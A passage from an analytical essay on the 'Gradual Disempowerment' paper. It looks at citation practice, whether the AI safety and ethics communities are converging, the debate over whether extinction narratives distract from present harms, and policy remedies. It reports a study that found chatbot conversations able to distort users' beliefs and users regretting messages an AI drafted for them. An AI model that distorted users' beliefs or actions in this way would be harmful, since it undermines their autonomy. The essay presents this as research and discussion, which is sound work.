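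Citations also help readers judge how much support a conclusion has. Bales argues that harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could make one another much worse and together cause a catastrophe, even if AI systems have no unlimited ambitions and no single government or company dominates the world. He finished his paper on 15 February 2025, less than three weeks after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. He cites Kasirzadeh's related account in his first footnote and says that the two accounts' different framings and evidence strengthen the case for taking such dangers seriously.

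Two researchers who reach a similar conclusion provide more support for it than one only to the extent that their reasoning is independent. Bales and Kasirzadeh both draw on Ord and Bostrom for what counts as an existential risk and on Korinek for what automation could do to workers, so a mistake in those sources could affect both. Readers can discover this overlap only because both papers list their sources. When authors leave out a predecessor they have read, readers can mistake a repeated argument for an independent one.

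### When an omission is a fault

The complaint that Kulveit and colleagues gave too little credit to earlier work is weak if it accuses them of dishonesty or carelessness. Nothing in the public record suggests that they took an argument from someone and hid its source. They did not claim in the abstract to be first, and their section on earlier work names the writers who came closest to their conclusion. No paper can cite everything, so a missing citation may be an innocent omission.

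The stronger complaint is that the omitted work would have improved the argument, whoever had the idea first. Many of the scholars whom Kulveit and colleagues left out have spent their careers collecting evidence about how well today's institutions serve people. If Kulveit and colleagues had read that evidence, they might have made their footnote about justice part of the main argument.

It might also have changed their proposal to measure the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A company could get the same score whether AI had replaced a few directors or a works council representing thousands of employees, but the employees would lose much more influence in the second case. A researcher who started from Birhane's question about who benefits and who is harmed would also record who used to make each decision and whom it affected.

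## Whether the framing brought the research communities together

A few authors' reference lists show whom they have read, but not whether whole research communities have started to work together. Signs of that would include people from different groups citing one another, writing papers together, speaking at the same events or asking governments for the same policies. It would suggest a divide if the groups described the same harm in different words, declined to answer each other, or competed for attention and money. Both kinds of sign can appear at once, since two researchers may attend the same conference every year and never read each other's papers.

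Nearly all the measurements concern AI safety and AI ethics. Nobody appears to have measured how far either field is from economics or from the proponents of AI as normal technology.

### Co-authors, conferences and vocabulary

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller searched about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant matches. About one in ten of the 6,442 remaining papers contained keywords from both lists.

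Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving safety researchers and 68.2% for those involving ethics researchers, which implies about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two. This separation is large, since only about half of collaborations would have stayed within one field if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

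But the divide may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Roytburg and Miller's three percentages fit together exactly if they counted only two groups, yet their own scoring gave just over half of the authors a mixed record. They seem to have either left these authors out or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would hide the people most likely to work across the divide.

They also found that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-author chains linking the two fields, and concluded that contact depends on a handful of people. But most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. It arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, and the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Better evidence that the fields are far apart is that only 16.9% of pairs across them are within five steps of each other, compared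 with 21.5% under random labels.

None of this can show whether *Gradual Disempowerment* changed anything. The study leaves out preprints, citations, and the 2025 proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine learning conferences. Kulveit and colleagues presented their position paper at ICML that year, so the study excludes it.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, do include those proceedings. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they outnumbered ethics papers (1,213) for the first time. About two thirds of the ethics papers and nearly all the safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language, but only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics.

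The two fields also rely on different evidence.

| What the abstract shows | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Some of this gap follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro deliberately defined safety narrowly, centring it on misuse, misalignment and loss of control, and usually counted work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this, and for racial harm they also checked each abstract's vocabulary separately from its label. Only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety.

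Their data extend past January 2025, but not far enough to show much about the framing's effect. Many papers at the 2025 conferences were probably under way before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out. Only 28 of the safety papers in all six years dealt mainly with governance, policy or strategy, the category closest to Kulveit and colleagues' subject. Even if *Gradual Disempowerment* had doubled interest in such questions, the totals would hardly have changed.

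In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give a more hopeful picture, largely because they define AI safety much more broadly. They searched two databases for research on AI that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, followed references from 11 influential papers, and ended with 383 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, a practical problem with no particular connection to extinction. They argue that treating AI safety as being about existential risk may exclude people who do this work and make others resist safety measures.

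That is a good argument for a wider definition. The review shows that the subject is broad, but it doesn't show that the communities talk to each other, because an engineer who teaches a program to cope with blurred photographs may have no contact with either one. The review's search also closed on 1 November 2023, almost 15 months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

Repeating the co-authorship study on the 2026 and 2027 proceedings would be more informative, although it would still have to separate the paper's influence from other influences in those years. There is some reason to expect little change. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that present harms from AI could worsen other existential risks, and offered this as a bridge between the two fields. Most of the papers that Silva and Oduro studied came out after that, so one good bridging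 argument was evidently not enough to bring the two communities together.

### Who has taken up the argument

There doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of who cites *Gradual Disempowerment* by field. Six later works that discuss the idea by name give a rough impression, but they are a convenience sample, and a citation index search could give a different one.

None of the six works discussed here appears to have come out in an economics journal or at one of the main AI ethics conferences. Tom Davidson and Zvi Mowshowitz wrote for readers interested in AI safety, and Sahoo wrote a workshop paper about governance after AGI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a gradual disempowerment scenario into a flow chart, in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford basic necessities. *Who's in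 Charge?* measures disempowerment in the use of a chatbot. Jedlička's critique comes from an institute of philosophy.

Jedlička does connect the fields in one respect, by placing Kulveit and colleagues' account in the same new class of scenarios as Kasirzadeh's and two others. He thus treats work from AI safety and work that draws on AI ethics as parts of one literature, though he criticises both.

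*Who's in Charge?* is the most interesting of the six because it looks for disempowerment in a system people already use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using a tool that protects users' privacy, and rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem was potential to distort beliefs, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

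Among conversations with user feedback, the share with such potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of people who leave feedback may have changed over that year, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The study also found some actual harm, including cases where people sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it.

AI ethics scholars have long asked for evidence like this about real people using a real product. But two of the study's four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two listed Anthropic as their affiliation. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the idea's originators are studying present-day systems than that another community has adopted the idea.

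The study's definition of disempowerment would also leave many AI ethics scholars unsatisfied. It treats people as *situationally* empowered if they understand their circumstances and act on their own values, even in prison. A woman who knew she owed nothing under Robodebt, and fought the demand for years because she thought it unjust, would have counted as empowered throughout. The authors sensibly chose a form of disempowerment they could detect in a single conversation, but it excludes the government department's power over her.

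### Who came to the workshops

Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper, have tried to bring in other disciplines. They organised a first workshop, held on 14 July 2025, according to Schaeffer (2025) in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A Schwartz Reisman Institute article, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, lists 13 speakers, most of them from AI research or AI policy organisations. Morgan MacInnes came from political science and Kirthana Singh Khurana from law, but none of the 13 was listed with an economics department.

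MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI spoke next and disagreed. He used game theory to argue that when only two states compete, both can stably maintain their citizens' welfare. Much of the other debate about the paper lacks this kind of direct argument about whether competition makes states abandon people.

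The second workshop, in December 2025, included Korinek, whose lecture became its best-known contribution. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* also announced two philosophers of AI ethics, Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. Gabriel was to speak on resisting disempowerment, and Kasirzadeh on taking human power after AGI seriously. For the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* named Krier and Michael Muthukrishna, who was to speak on cultural evolution, as well as Christiano and Critch from AI safety. The announcements show whom the organisers hoped to hear, though some of those named may not have attended.

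Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear in any of the three line-ups, and neither do Gebru, Bender, Birhane or the other well-known critics whom the paper's bibliography omits. The lists don't show whether the organisers invited them. Part of the reason for their absence may be that the announcement for the second workshop asked participants to assume that AI will eventually be transformative and that people will be able to control or align it. The second assumption might make outsiders more comfortable, because it sets aside the fear of a takeover. But someone who thinks the first assumption is the main mistake, or who wants to discuss today's systems, would have had little reason to apply.

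The workshops have therefore brought in individual economists and ethicists more than their research communities. They also hadn't produced a shared plan by August 2025. In his *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud wrote that the best available plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

One obstacle to cooperation is the belief that focusing on existential risk diverts attention from people whom AI is harming now. If that belief is correct, AI ethics scholars would have good reason to avoid any argument that AI could lead to existential catastrophe, including a gradual one.

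Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about one topic, which was AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

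In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, they lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points out of 10, but this drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

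This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people who worry about extinction stop caring about discrimination or lost jobs. But participants saw the headlines only once, and they could rate every risk highly. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide its time, so four days on extinction leave six for everything else. A foundation has to divide its grants in the same way. The experiments did not observe such decisions. The second experiment asked participants about their support for AI policies, but the article's main text doesn't report the results.

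*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

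Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also considered the institutional version of the distraction argument, including the claim that existential risk has drawn legislators' attention towards future systems. They found the argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. This is some evidence against the argument, but attention to present harms might have grown faster without competition from existential risk.

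Silva and Oduro's figures have the same limitation. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5 to 7% of all accepted papers while safety papers multiplied, so safety research didn't obviously displace ethics research. Silva and Oduro are more concerned that the AI safety community used its money and political connections to decide which harms count. They point out that most AI companies' frameworks for dangerous capabilities contain no threshold for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. As a result, a model that treats Black applicants unfairly usually can't trigger a company's strictest safeguards, as one that helps with a weapon can. But companies designed these frameworks for catastrophes and may deal with discrimination elsewhere, so the omission doesn't prove that concern about catastrophes pushed out concern about discrimination.

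Wording can divide people even when they agree on the evidence. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the experiments but objected strongly to Hoes calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced them. Silva and Oduro use harsher language, following Gebru and Torres in tracing the intellectual roots of AI safety to eugenics. Better citation alone probably wouldn't persuade a researcher who believes this to write a paper with AI safety researchers.

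Gradual disempowerment could in principle avoid some of this quarrel, because it concerns jobs, culture and government, which people already worry about. But the headlines in the experiments came from 2024, before the paper existed, and nobody seems to have tested how readers respond to a gradual scenario. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) dismisses existential risk partly because AI hadn't shown strategic misalignment or improved itself recursively, and calls for governments to deal with lost jobs and concentrated computing power instead. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario starts with lost jobs and concentrated power, and requires neither strategic misalignment nor recursive self-improvement. The remaining disagreement is about whether these harms could become permanent for everyone.

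Some campaigners have already moved towards present harms for practical reasons. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that warnings about harms close to home, such as job loss or damage to mental health, mobilise the public better than warnings about extinction. They work for advocacy and policy organisations, so this is advice about persuasion. AI ethics scholars might welcome these campaigners as allies, or suspect them of using familiar harms to win support for a different cause.

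### What each group would do about it

Groups that disagree about the danger can still support the same policies. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for more research and data, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society. Almost everyone can find something to support in so broad a list, so agreements and conflicts are easier to see in specific proposals.

| Remedy | Main supporters | Main difficulty |
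|---|---|---|
| Taxing AI income or sharing ownership | Korinek and Lockwood; Trammell and Patel | Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would come to depend on the state |
| Stronger unions and low unemployment | Bivens and Zipperer | Both work best while employers need people |
| Human oversight | Narayanan and Kapoor, through audits and checks on risky cases | People who must approve everything tend to become rubber stamps |
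| More competition between AI companies | Narayanan and Kapoor | Competition may also push people out of decisions |
| Resilience and early warning | Narayanan and Kapoor | A slow loss may set off no alarm |
| Democratic control of corporations | Mühlhoff | Companies can use their wealth to resist it |

Despite their quarrels, the research communities partly agree about oversight. Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Green all doubt, for different reasons, that having a person approve every decision will work for long. All three would seek protection from institutions as well as from individual reviewers. They could probably support a law requiring companies to report which important decisions they have handed to AI and who can reverse them. AI ethics scholars would add that companies should also report whom the decisions affect.

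The groups disagree less about whether to collect taxes than about what the taxes would achieve. Korinek and Lockwood want to replace the revenue that now comes from taxing wages, while Kulveit and colleagues ask what would make a government keep paying people it no longer needed. Share ownership is more promising common ground. Shares are harder to take away than payments, which partly answers Kulveit and colleagues' worry. Trammell and Patel also want a global agreement on capital taxes, which would fit Kulveit and colleagues' call for international coordination.

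The sharpest conflict is over competition. Suppose one bank makes nearly all the loans in a country. It can afford to keep its human loan officers, but it can also afford to buy political influence. If the government splits it into ten, each new bank has less influence over politicians, which Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome. But each also has more reason to replace its loan officers with AI before the others do, which follows from Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

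The government could get the first effect and limit the second by making all ten banks follow the same rule, such as letting anyone refused a loan appeal to an employee with the power to overturn the decision. No bank could then undercut the others by dismissing all such employees. The rule resembles the regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor credit with ending earlier races to the bottom, and it would also give rejected applicants the kind of recourse AI ethics scholars ask for. Its cost would grow as AI made the rest of the bank cheaper to run, and all ten banks would have the same reason to lobby against it.
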